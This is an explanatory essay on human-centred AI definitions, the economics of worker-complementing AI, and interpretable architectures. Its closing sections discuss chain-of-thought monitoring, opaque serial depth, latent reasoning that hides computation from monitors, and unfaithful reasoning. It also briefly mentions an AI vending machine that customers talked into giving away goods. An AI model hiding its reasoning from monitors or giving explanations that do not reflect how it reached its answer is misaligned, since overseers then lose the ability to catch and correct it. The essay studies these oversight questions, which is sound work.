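Both of these reviews added their own definitions, as did Schmager and colleagues. Under the Schmager definition, designers should use established methods to find out what the people involved and affected need and value, and augmentation and control are the main ways of meeting those needs.

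Bevilacqua and colleagues (2025), in *Framing the Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Concepts and Methods*, looked for studies that had applied human-centred AI in design. Of the 1,035 records their search returned, 14 met their criteria, and only eight of those described a design method. None of them allowed a comparison of design techniques. They concluded that current principles are often vague and hard to put into practice. The search covered three databases and ended in October 2023, so it surely missed some work. Still, the field had published hundreds of papers on what human-centred design ought to be and, by this count, almost no tests of whether it makes better systems.

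### What practitioners think

In *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?*, Pyae (2025) asked 120 professionals who work with AI to rate the importance of 26 attributes on a scale from 1 to 7. To choose the attributes, he first extracted 78 from 81 definitions, which came from academic papers, companies and international bodies. He kept the 15 that occurred in more than half of the definitions, and a panel of 15 experts helped him choose 11 more.

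"Human values" ranked first with an average of 5.91, followed by "human benefits" at 5.75. "Human control", which is central to Shneiderman's framework, averaged 5.38. Opinions on it varied more than on the other leading attributes, with a standard deviation of 1.45 compared with 1.08 for human values.

The gap between 5.91 and 5.38 is small, and respondents did not have to choose between attributes. Hardly anyone will call human values unimportant, whereas "control" brings specific drawbacks to mind, such as needing a person to stay at a desk and approve things. The attributes also overlap: "human benefits" reached the highest group and "human well-being" only the third, although it is hard to see how an AI system could benefit people without improving their well-being. The spread of opinion about control is probably the most informative result for designers, because it suggests that practitioners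 agree about the aims but disagree about how much authority the user should keep.

### Whether humans belong at the centre

The label "human-centred" can describe how a team works, even if it doesn't distinguish one team's motives from another's. Some critics doubt that it distinguishes anything, because no company describes its work as machine-centred, and engineers who pursue speed or accuracy generally think people will benefit. Boeing's engineers presumably wanted safe flights too, but when they built a system that could push a plane's nose down, they didn't ask what its pilots would need to know.

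A more philosophical objection is about the word "human". The French philosopher Michel Foucault argued in *The Order of Things* that the human being, as an object of scientific study, is a fairly recent idea and might one day disappear. If human nature is not fixed, a designer who appeals to it may be imposing the values of one culture. The danger is real, but most of the frameworks don't depend on a theory of human nature. Their guidance is to consult the people a system will affect, and those people can disagree with one another.

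It is also odd to prescribe more human involvement for bias that came from human data and human decisions. Whether it helps depends on who the added people are. A supervisor who shares the prejudices in the data will not help, but one from the group that the system treats badly might notice what its designers missed.

Another criticism is that people have put themselves at the centre for centuries, and other species and the climate have suffered as a result. The EU expert group partly addressed this by including environmental well-being in its requirements. Shneiderman also names protecting the environment as a broader goal, but neither of his two axes measures it. Software that gave a mining company's operators perfect control over the destruction of a forest could still rate highly for human control.

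*Making sense of the 'Human' in human-centered AI* (2025) criticises the debate for neglecting politics. It draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who regarded political life as essential to human existence. Most frameworks are designed around a person using a system. But someone who is refused a loan by an algorithm never operates it, and would need a regulator, a court or a vote to influence it.

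### Replacement, enhancement and displacement

Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, argues that AI is necessarily human-centred. She defines AI as any relationship in which people seem to hand some of their mental work to an artefact. This definition includes an abacus and an alarm clock, which replaced people like Mary Smith, whose job in 1931 was waking London dockers. Human minds are always involved, whether those of users, programmers, or the badly paid workers who label data and correct chatbots' output. Guest objects that talk of intelligent machines hides their involvement.

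Guest intends the definition to be so wide that it doesn't separate AI from other technology. "Human-centred" still means something, because a system can depend on human labour at every stage and serve those humans badly, as Guest's example of the garment sweatshop shows. She in effect agrees, because she sorts the relationships into three types. Replacement is neutral and leaves people's abilities as they were. Enhancement is beneficial and gives them new skills. Displacement is harmful, takes skills away from them, and tends to hide the labour of others.

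In her calculator example, a child who has not yet learned to add can type in two numbers and get the answer. The child then skips the practice that would have taught addition, and is stuck when a sum exceeds what the calculator can display. This is displacement, and it is why schools keep calculators away from beginners. An adult who can already add loses nothing and saves time. Guest calls this replacement in her table, but at one point in her text she calls it "likely enhancement".

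That wavering points to a weakness in the scheme. The adult's calculator is enhancement if the term means getting more done, but replacement if it means gaining a new skill, because pressing buttons doesn't teach arithmetic. Guest concedes in a footnote that skills like long division may waste away, "but we tolerate this". By the strict wording of her scheme, a lost skill would suggest displacement. So the same adult's calculator can fit any of the three types, depending on which skills one thinks are worth keeping.

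The example shows that nobody can tell whether a calculator is good for people by examining the calculator, because the answer depends on who is using it and what they can already do. Most definitions miss this dependence on the user.

Guest then seems to abandon this insight, because she classes language models that write essays, image generators and companion chatbots as displacement in every case. If we apply the calculator example, a student who has a model write an essay resembles the child, but an experienced lawyer who has it draft a routine letter resembles the adult. Guest could answer that a calculator's results are well specified and easy to verify, whereas a chatbot's are not, and that the chatbot's makers rely on exploited workers. These serious differences are reasons to check the letter and pay the workers properly, but they don't show that the lawyer has lost the ability to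 write. Experiments are needed to find out whether people lose skills this way.

### Which systems the definitions exclude

A definition of human-centred AI can help people choose between kinds of AI only if it excludes some of them. Tahaei and colleagues define human-centred AI as including people's requirements and needs in design, development and deployment. Taken literally, that would include a slot machine whose makers had interviewed gamblers and designed it around what kept them playing. The OECD's principles and the EU expert group's general statement exclude gross abuses, but a developer choosing between an agent and a question-answering tool could claim that either one served humanity.

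The AI Act's outright bans mostly cover uses and effects, and regulators can fine companies that ignore the Act. Social scoring, for example, is illegal whether the software is a large language model or a simple formula. The Act's oversight rules come closer to restricting design, because a high-risk system that nobody could interrupt would break them.

Read literally, Xu's strict rule against replacing people excludes too much. It would have ruled out alarm clocks, which replaced workers such as Mary Smith. In his essay *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Shneiderman also calls for devices that empower people and do not replace them. Yet one of his favourite examples is the automatic lift, which he notes replaced a human operator. He evidently has the passenger in mind. A definition that forbids replacement has to state whose work it protects, because passengers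 and lift operators would probably disagree.

Shneiderman's framework clearly rules out a few designs. MCAS is one, and an agent that does unfamiliar and irreversible work faster than anyone can intervene should be another. Guest's scheme rules out more, including some of the world's most popular AI products, but only if she is right about how they affect their users.

None of these definitions deals much with how general a system should be. A chatbot that can discuss anything may or may not show its work, accept corrections and stop when told to, and the same is true of a program that only plans nurses' shifts. Anyone who wants narrow systems instead of general ones, or limits on scope like Suleyman's, needs an argument beyond human-centred design.

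## The economic case for AI that complements workers, 2019 to 2026

Designers who wanted AI to empower people rather than replace them rarely worked out how replacement affects pay, but economists did. From 2019, economists treated the choice among kinds of AI as a choice about the direction of technical change. Technology can take over tasks that people already do or give them new ones, and the balance between the two affects wages as well as output.

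Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argued in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2019) that AI could be used to automate work or to complement workers, but that developers were mostly using it for automation. They thought a similar focus on automation in earlier technology had already held back demand for labour, increased inequality and slowed productivity growth.

### Sharing a larger output

Labour's share is the part of total income that goes to workers. The rest goes to the owners of machines, software, buildings and other capital. Suppose an economy produces 100 and labour's share is 60 per cent. The table shows what happens if automation raises output, and what happens if new tasks raise it by the same amount.

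| | Output | Labour's share | Workers receive | Owners receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| After automation | 105 | 55% | 57.75 | 47.25 |
| After new tasks | 105 | 62% | 65.1 | 39.9 |

With automation, output grows from 100 to 105, but workers receive 55 per cent of it, or 57.75, which is less than they had before. With new tasks, output also reaches 105, but workers receive 62 per cent, or 65.1. Owners do much better under automation, so if they choose the technology, they have a reason to choose the one that is worse for workers.

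The example assumes that both routes raise output equally. If automation cuts labour's share to 55 per cent but raises output above about 109, workers still gain, and above about 118 they gain more than they would from the new tasks. Very productive automation can therefore be good for workers. The worst kind for them is only slightly better than the people it replaces, because it takes their tasks and adds little output. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" technology.

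### The Turing trap

The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson was more worried about power. The title of his paper *The Turing Trap* (2022) refers to the mathematician Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation. The paper argued that trying to imitate people leads researchers to build substitutes for them. A substitute does a worker's job, whereas a complement makes the worker more valuable, as a bulldozer does for its driver.

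People whose knowledge a company needs can insist on good pay and a say in decisions. Nobody can take that knowledge from them and sell it, but a company can own and copy software that contains it. A fully automated economy could in principle share its income widely, but Brynjolfsson worried that the people living on that income would depend on whoever controlled the machines and would be unable to resist a cut. He called this the trap because concentrated wealth tends to bring political power, which helps keep the wealth concentrated. He compared this to free trade, where economists had expected the winners to compensate the losers, but the winners did not.

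He also thought automation was the less ambitious goal. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, clay pots and horse-drawn carts, but no modern medicine. Most of the value economies have added since then came from new goods and services.

One of Brynjolfsson's modern examples is less convincing. He contrasts Amazon, which reinvented bookselling, with a bookshop that merely replaces its cashiers with robots. Amazon gave customers more choice, but it did little to augment cashiers. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) describes the distinction between automation and augmentation as "conceptually vague, empirically undertested", and blames an economic model that concentrates the wealth from automation. Brynjolfsson accepted that most technologies both automate and augment, and that the outcome depends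 heavily on how people deploy them.

### Five kinds of technology

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (February 2026), the MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson tried to make the distinction more precise. They call a technology pro-worker if it expands what workers can do and so makes their skills and expertise more valuable. Expertise is well paid only if an employer needs it and few people have it. Crossing guards and air traffic controllers both keep people from colliding, but guards earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000, mainly because almost anyone can learn to be a guard in a few days.

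The paper sorts technologies into five categories, most of which it illustrates with electrical work.

| Category | Example | Value of expertise | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: speeds up workers' existing tasks | Electric cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Hardly changes |
| Capital-augmenting: improves an existing machine | Lighter, faster stripper | Could rise or fall | Hardly changes |
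| Automating: takes over workers' tasks | Cable-installing robot | Falls | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling: lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | Clip-on blood-oxygen meter | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | Could rise or fall |
| Task-creating: gives people work that did not exist | Fibre-optic networks | Rises | Rises |

"Labour-augmenting" here covers only tools that make people faster at what they already do, which is narrower than the usual meaning of augmentation. Such tools do not always raise pay. Suppose a cable stripper lets an electrician install 50 per cent more cable in a day. If the price of installation falls by 20 per cent, the electrician takes in 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as much as before. If the price falls by 40 per cent, the electrician takes in only 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times as much, and customers gain at the electrician's expense.

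Acemoglu and colleagues regard only the creation of new tasks as unambiguously pro-worker. Fibre-optic networks, for example, raised demand for labour because they required people to plan, install and maintain them. Few people had these skills at first, and no existing specialists lost out. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. This creation of new work helps to explain why two centuries of automation have not driven labour's share of income towards zero.

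The word "unambiguously" is still a little strong. After 1980, automation mostly removed factory and clerical work, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial. The people who lost their jobs often lacked the education for the new work.

### Three tools for aircraft mechanics

The paper's main example is three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The United States had 161,000 of these mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000.

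1. The Automator uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to tell an untrained person exactly what to do. Airlines no longer need certified mechanics, so they stop paying for them.
2. The Assistant studies a trained mechanic's photographs, data and notes, then suggests tests and repairs. It also does the paperwork and generates practice cases. Mechanics can take on harder problems, though novices can now compete for work that used to go to experienced colleagues.
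3. Liftoff teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Almost nobody does that work yet, so the mechanics who learn it take nobody's job.

Acemoglu and colleagues class the first tool as automation, the second as mostly pro-worker with some expertise-levelling, and the third as fully pro-worker. They concede that even the Automator would help some workers, by opening the trade to people who now earn less elsewhere. App-based taxis had a similar effect. The number of drivers rose sharply between 2000 and 2018, while their average earnings fell from 67 to 55 per cent of the national average.

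A developer cannot always tell these categories apart by looking at the software. The paper describes an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their tasks and checks the results, and compares it with the app Amazon uses to direct and dismiss some of its delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two use similar technology and differ mainly in what their owners intend. They say that pro-worker AI is not a fundamentally distinct technology. Their case is therefore at least as much about how employers use AI products as about which ones to build, and it gives little reason to prefer one architecture to another.

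There is little evidence from real products. An assistant from Schneider Electric, an equipment maker, reportedly halves the time engineers take to write maintenance reports, but nobody has data on how it affects wages. The best evidence comes from a Chinese delivery platform, which added a tool that converts speech to text and back for couriers with hearing impairments. These couriers had been getting more bad reviews than others with similar experience, and the tool closed the gap. But phoning customers was not a new task, so under the paper's scheme the tool looks more like levelling than task creation.

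### Why firms might automate too much

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest several reasons why profit-seeking firms may not buy pro-worker tools, even when the tools would make staff more productive. One is that some employees earn more than they could elsewhere because their employer depends on what they know. Economists call the excess a rent, and managers can capture it by making those employees easier to replace. Suppose a firm takes in 100, pays its workers 60 and keeps 40. A new system reduces its takings to 95 but lets almost anyone do the work, so the firm pays only 50 and keeps 45. The owners gain 5 and the workers lose 10, which leaves the two groups poorer overall.

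Developers have their own reasons to favour automation. The leading companies already sell it to businesses, start-ups build what those companies might buy, and many researchers regard AGI as the field's highest goal. Simon Johnson, one of the paper's three authors, also blames habit, telling MIT Sloan that replacing people "does not require much management imagination".

Brynjolfsson also points to taxes and training. In 2021 the top US federal tax rate was 37 per cent on wages but 20 per cent on long-term capital gains, so the tax system favoured a business with few employees over an equally profitable one with many. Firms also train workers too little, because competitors can hire them afterwards.

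These mechanisms are plausible, but their combined effect is unknown. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that they have only anecdotes about how much investment goes into automation. In the abstract of the Brookings version, they write that market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment" in pro-worker AI, but their wording in the National Bureau of Economic Research version, "may lead to underinvestment", fits the evidence better.

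They consider nine kinds of policy. The most concrete proposals are for health care and education, where American governments pay a large part of the bills and could buy tools that help nurses and teachers do more. Governments would need their own AI experts to do this well, and could use research grants and prize competitions to encourage designs that complement workers. The other proposals are to tax labour and software equally, enforce competition law, give workers a say in how employers use AI, protect people whose work companies use to train AI, and relax licensing rules.

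Looser licensing would let a nurse with good software do some of a doctor's work. That may be an excellent idea, but it promotes expertise-levelling, which the paper does not call unambiguously pro-worker. Brynjolfsson preferred broad incentives, such as equal taxes, because he doubted that any official could tell in advance which technologies would augment people.

### Whether "pro-worker" means better

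Joshua Gans, an economist who also wants technology to make incomes more equal, was annoyed by the paper and doubted that anyone knows what pro-worker AI is. He saw a paradox in the definition, which requires a pro-worker technology to expand what workers can do and also make their expertise more valuable. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and a tool that gives it to more people makes it less scarce.

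Gans compared such tools to education. Literacy paid well when few people could read, and universal schooling removed that advantage. Nobody calls schooling anti-worker, but Gans argued that, by the paper's logic, its effect on workers would be ambiguous.

In a hypothetical workforce, ten specialists earn 100 each and 90 assistants earn 30 each, for a total of 3,700. A new tool lets 40 of the assistants do specialist work. If pay for that work falls to 60, the workers together earn 50 × 60 + 50 × 30 = 4,500. If it falls to 40, they earn 3,500. In both cases, 40 assistants earn more, the ten original specialists earn much less, and customers probably pay less. It is reasonable to call the effect on workers ambiguous, but most people would want to know more than that before deciding whether to welcome the tool.

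Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipated Gans's objection, writing that technologies outside their definition are not necessarily undesirable and that "pro-worker" and "socially desirable" do not always coincide. Their classification can therefore still describe who gains and loses, but the objection makes the "pro-worker" label a poor guide to which technologies governments should promote.

He also complained that the paper never identifies a clear market failure, as economists did for fossil fuels, whose price leaves out the cost of pollution. He called the proposals a "laundry list" with no obvious link to any such failure. That criticism seems too harsh about taxes, where the bias is easy to state and the remedy follows directly. It is fairer about putting AI experts in government, which would be sensible whatever kind of AI companies were building.

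### What automation offers

Workers are also customers, and automation makes many things cheaper. It can give people expertise they could not otherwise afford. Without an automated adviser, someone who cannot pay for a lawyer usually gets no legal advice, and a tool that makes lawyers more valuable helps that person only if it also lowers legal fees.

Acemoglu and colleagues concede most of this. They write that nothing is fundamentally wrong with automation, and that it can raise wages even as it lowers labour's share of income. They point out that managing investments and measuring blood sugar once took considerable expertise and are now cheap and easy. They expect driverless taxis to become safer, more convenient and perhaps cheaper than taxis with drivers, although ride-hailing drivers could lose their work altogether.

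Their remaining objection is that customers each gain a little, while the losses fall heavily on people whose training has lost its value. A government could tax the gains and compensate those people, and highly productive automation might then leave everyone better off. Anyone who expects governments to do this has much less reason to steer developers away from such automation. The main reason to doubt that they will is Brynjolfsson's example of free trade.

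### The figures for late 2026

If companies were automating faster than they created new tasks, labour's share of income should be falling, and in the United States it is. In businesses outside farming, it fell from 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 to 53.7 per cent in early 2026, according to Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). It fell again to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter, the lowest on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. By a different measure, employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. That put 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

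But most of the decline in labour's share happened before anyone used language models at work. By 2010 the share was already between 54 and 57 per cent, where it mostly stayed until recently. Economists also disagree about how much of the long decline to attribute to automation, to workers' weaker bargaining power and to changes in how businesses record income, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026).

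Inflation may explain part of the latest drop in labour's share. Hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.7 per cent in the second quarter, but fell at a rate of 3.1 per cent after adjusting for consumer prices (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). When prices rise faster than pay, labour's share can fall even if no machine has taken over a task.

Productivity rose at an annual rate of 1.4 per cent in the same quarter, which does not suggest rapid automation. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the economy's surprising productivity gains so far predate AI. The figures are consistent with the warning about labour's share, but they do not show that AI caused the fall or that a different kind of AI would have prevented it.

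Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, said in November 2026 that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, and some evidence of AI adding jobs. He also saw signs that AI was replacing workers in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced workers, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). If those signs hold up, they raise a problem for the example of the mechanic's Assistant, which should be particularly useful to juniors. An employer could instead give the tool to senior staff and hire fewer juniors. The firm would later run short of experts, much as Bainbridge's plants relied on skills that new operators had no chance to learn.

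### Whether AI is still too unreliable to act alone

Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be better at collaborating than at automating in most expert work, because it makes too many mistakes to act alone. They argue that an automated system has to be nearly flawless, while a tool like a stethoscope only has to help the doctor. One of their examples is an AI-run vending machine that customers talked into giving away PlayStations.

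This claim is no longer true in general, and may never have been. Waymo's cars crash, but less often than human drivers do, and that is enough to replace a driver. Coding agents work for hours without anyone approving each step. The paper lists driving, coding, translation and medical diagnosis among the fields where AI will probably automate many core roles.

An unreliable system can also replace most of a workforce if people can check its work quickly. Suppose an agent gets 80 per cent of its tasks right, each task would take a person an hour, and a check takes five minutes. If people check everything and redo the failures, the average time per task is 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 17 minutes, so the firm needs fewer than a third as many people for the same output. If a check takes 50 minutes, the average is 62 minutes, which is longer than doing the task without the agent.

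The premise therefore holds best where checking is slow or a mistake is irreversible, as in surgery. Even there, a human partner does not always help. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies in which some combinations of people and AI did worse than one of them alone. Better ways of checking would also reduce the number of tasks where the premise holds. Designs such as white-box agents, whose workings people can inspect, are attractive for control, but they could also speed up the replacement of workers by making supervision easier.

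Acemoglu and colleagues admire Licklider's vision of partnership, and their practical case has the same weakness as his because it depends on what machines cannot yet do. They believe AGI is distant, but they admit they cannot rule it out and want society to prepare for several possible futures. If AI becomes reliable at most expert work, Brynjolfsson's argument about power will matter more, because workers have little bargaining power when nobody needs their work. But that argument supports taxing AI or spreading its ownership at least as well as it supports designing AI that depends on people.

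## Architectures proposed as easier to inspect or steer, 2019 to 2026

The economists who want AI to complement workers don't think this requires a fundamentally distinct technology, but keeping AI under human control might. People can correct a system more easily if they can see how it reached its result, and some architectures show more of that process than others. Several groups of researchers have therefore argued for choosing an architecture partly by how well people can inspect or steer it.

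### Three rules against a secret score

American courts use a score called COMPAS to help decide on bail and parole. It takes more than 130 factors and estimates how likely someone is to be arrested again, but the company that sells it keeps the formula secret. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which a journal published in 2019, the Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin set it against this model:

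1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County in Florida, the rules and COMPAS were about equally accurate. A program called CORELS had found the rules by looking for the list with the lowest value of

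share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules.

Here λ is how much accuracy the user would give up to have one fewer rule. Suppose λ is 0.01, and a three-rule list misclassifies 34 per cent of people. It scores 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. A five-rule list that misclassifies 33 per cent scores 0.33 + 0.05 = 0.38, so the program chooses the shorter list.

Rudin mainly criticized the popular practice of training a second, simpler model to explain an opaque one. The explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it were, people could use the simpler model and discard the original. The simpler model can also match the original's predictions while relying on different factors. Criminal history correlates with race in American data, so a simple model could match most of a risk score's predictions by using race, even if the score never does. A judge who read that explanation would wrongly conclude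 that the score used race.

Longer questionnaires are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks get 1 per cent of entries wrong, about 73 per cent of questionnaires with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3 per cent of those with three.

COMPAS is a slightly awkward example for an argument about architecture. Rudin notes that its documentation suggests people could understand the model if the company published it, so the obstacle is secrecy rather than complexity. The readable rules aren't obviously fair either, since they predict an arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those with clean records. But anyone can see that the rules do this and object, which they can't do with a secret formula.

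She also argued more broadly that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and readability when the data consist of meaningful facts like ages and dates. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the results of different algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Her team gained much more by reading the models to find and fix errors in the data. She admitted that readable models take more expertise and computing to build. She suggested that governments should forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least make sellers report how accurate the readable alternatives are. That seems sensible for risk scores, but it doesn't help someone choosing a chatbot, because no short list of rules can do what a chatbot does.

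### Concepts that a doctor can correct

Rudin's rules use facts people already understand, but an X-ray is a grid of pixels. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) divides the task between two networks. The first estimates ten things that radiologists look for in a knee X-ray, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. The second, which is smaller, uses only those ten estimates to grade the arthritis. A radiologist who thinks a "bone spur" is a flaw in the image can change that estimate and see how the grade changes.

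The bottleneck reduced accuracy little, if at all. On a severity scale from 0 to 3, its typical error was 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, the best bottleneck model named the wrong species 19.9 per cent of the time, compared with 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten X-ray estimates with the true values, the severity error fell to about 0.3. The true values came from the dataset, so a busy radiologist's corrections might not reduce the error as much.

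They also pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species the same kind of background in training and shuffling the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 63 per cent of the birds wrong and the bottleneck models 48 to 50 per cent, presumably because traits such as wing colour were less closely tied to the background in training than species was.

Somebody has to label the concepts in the training data, and the list of concepts may leave out something important. A designer can add a direct route from the image to the answer, but correcting a concept then doesn't change what the model infers through that route.

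A deeper objection is that a part of the network with a human name may not mean what its name suggests. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found that the parts of the input the concepts depended on made no sense to a person. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) identifies a reason. Ordinary training ensures that one can work out the concept from its part of the network, but doesn't stop that part from carrying other information. For example, the "bone spur" value might be 0.9 for older patients and 0.8 for younger ones, and the second network could learn to use the difference. A doctor who corrected the value would then unknowingly erase a clue about age. Koh and colleagues had seen something similar in a version trained with little weight on the concepts, where entering the true values made the grades slightly worse.

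### Networks with most of their connections removed

Researchers at OpenAI tried to make a language model's own workings simple enough to follow, since nobody could list in advance the concepts such a model needs. In an ordinary "dense" network, nearly all the weights (the strengths of the connections) are in use, so each part affects many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

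They then gave the models 20 simple tasks and looked for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could do each one. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. One task was to close quoted text with the right mark, single or double. Near the input, one part detects a quotation mark and another registers which kind it is. A later part finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end. The whole circuit has 12 parts and nine connections.

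Another circuit averages over the brackets so far to determine whether a list should close with one bracket or two. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure is much better evidence of understanding than a clear diagram of the circuit.

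Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable capability. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones, but hope for a series of them up to the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020. A researcher also needed about a day to understand a single circuit.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people could explain many of the remaining weights individually, which they could not do in dense models. But no company will sell a product that costs hundreds of times as much to run as its competitors', so the method is more likely to be used in research, as a guide to what to look for in ordinary models.

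### Reasoning in words or in hidden numbers

One kind of readability took less work to achieve and came about almost by accident. Nearly all leading language models use the transformer architecture, which handles text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token up through a fixed stack of layers. Results can move up the stack and forward to later tokens, but they can't go back down. A model that needs more steps than the stack allows has to write its results into its chain of thought, which people can read, and then read them back in at the bottom layer.

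In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by some 40 researchers from rival companies and elsewhere, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues concluded that any long enough series of reasoning steps must pass through the model's written words. The most severe harms probably require long planning, so people or other programs that read the words have a chance to notice it. The argument guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears, not that people will understand it or that the incriminating part will be included. Korbak and colleagues also observed that models often write out their reasoning when they don't need to, but considered that habit less dependable.

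Other architectures would remove the need for words. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes one such model, COCONUT, which takes the list of numbers at the top of the stack and feeds it straight back in at the bottom. The attraction is capacity, since one token chosen from a vocabulary of 150,000 conveys at most about 17 bits of information, while a list of 2,000 numbers can convey thousands. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that the extra capacity may also fill with noise and spurious correlations.

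In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind measure the difference by the length of the longest chain of calculations a model can do between one readable point and the next. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the number of values in each internal list, T the number of tokens, and C the number of steps of thought. The example uses L = 50, D = 4,096, T = 65,536 and C = 10,000, and leaves out constant factors.

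| Architecture | Opaque depth grows with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in words | L × (log T + log D) | 1,400 |
| Recurrent network, which passes hidden results from token to token | (L + T) × log D | 787,000 |
| Transformer that reasons in hidden numbers | L × C × (log T + log D) | 14 million |
| Any model with an unreadable permanent memory | No limit | No limit |

Opaque depth is an upper limit on how much reasoning a model could do without putting it into words, and a model may do far less. The measure also depends on what counts as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma drafts a whole block of text and revises it repeatedly, passing hidden numbers from one revision to the next. If those numbers count as unreadable, its opaque depth is 28.6 times that of the similar Gemma 4, which writes one token at a time. But Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) found in *How Transparent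 is DiffusionGemma?* that restricting the hidden numbers to the few most likely tokens at each position did not reduce performance. Those tokens were mostly guesses at the final text, and counting them as readable reduces the ratio to 1.1. In tests, a monitor could learn about as much from DiffusionGemma's reasoning as from Gemma 4's. Engels and colleagues warn that a similar model with different training could be much more opaque, so developers would have to test each one.

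In September 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a new technique had improved OpenAI's Astra model but would make it reveal less of its thinking. According to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, the technique is recurrent depth, which sends each token through the same layers more than once to get more performance from a smaller, cheaper model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny using it, but replied that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. If so, Astra still has to write down most long reasoning, which makes it very different from the hidden-number model in the table.

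Even so, OpenAI reported that monitors could use Astra's chain of thought substantially less well than that of its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Korbak, who had moved to OpenAI by then, attributed the decrease to greater intelligence, not changes in architecture, Gizmodo reported. He may well be right, since a more able model can do more before it needs to write anything. But that would be worse for people who want to choose a readable architecture, because the same design would become less readable as models improved.

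OpenAI calls preserving this kind of monitoring a core goal of its research. It has also said that it won't accept further losses in monitorability beyond some limit, which it did not define. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wants companies to publish externally verified information on how much reasoning their architectures allow that isn't put into words, and proposes opaque depth as the measure. Without this information, outsiders can't check Pachocki's figure.

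### How far the words reflect the computation

A model's written reasoning helps people inspect it only if that reasoning is related to how the model gets its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the question shapes the written steps and the steps shape the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, the model goes straight from question to answer, and the steps may look sensible even though they didn't affect the answer.

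Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that uses the hint says so. In work that *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews, models trained by reinforcement learning acknowledged the hint less than 20 per cent of the time. Models also sometimes keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer, according to research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) concludes that the main danger is misplaced trust, because an explanation can be persuasive without being true.

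These results weaken Korbak's argument less than they seem to. Taking a hint requires hardly any reasoning, so a model can do it without writing anything down, while his argument concerns problems too long to solve that way. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tested this difference by putting errors into a model's written reasoning and checking whether they affected what followed. The difficulty of the task affected how much the reasoning mattered. Monitors also need only enough information to notice that something is wrong, not a complete account. I would not rely on a chain of thought to explain why a model refused someone a loan, but it may still reveal a plan that takes 50 steps.

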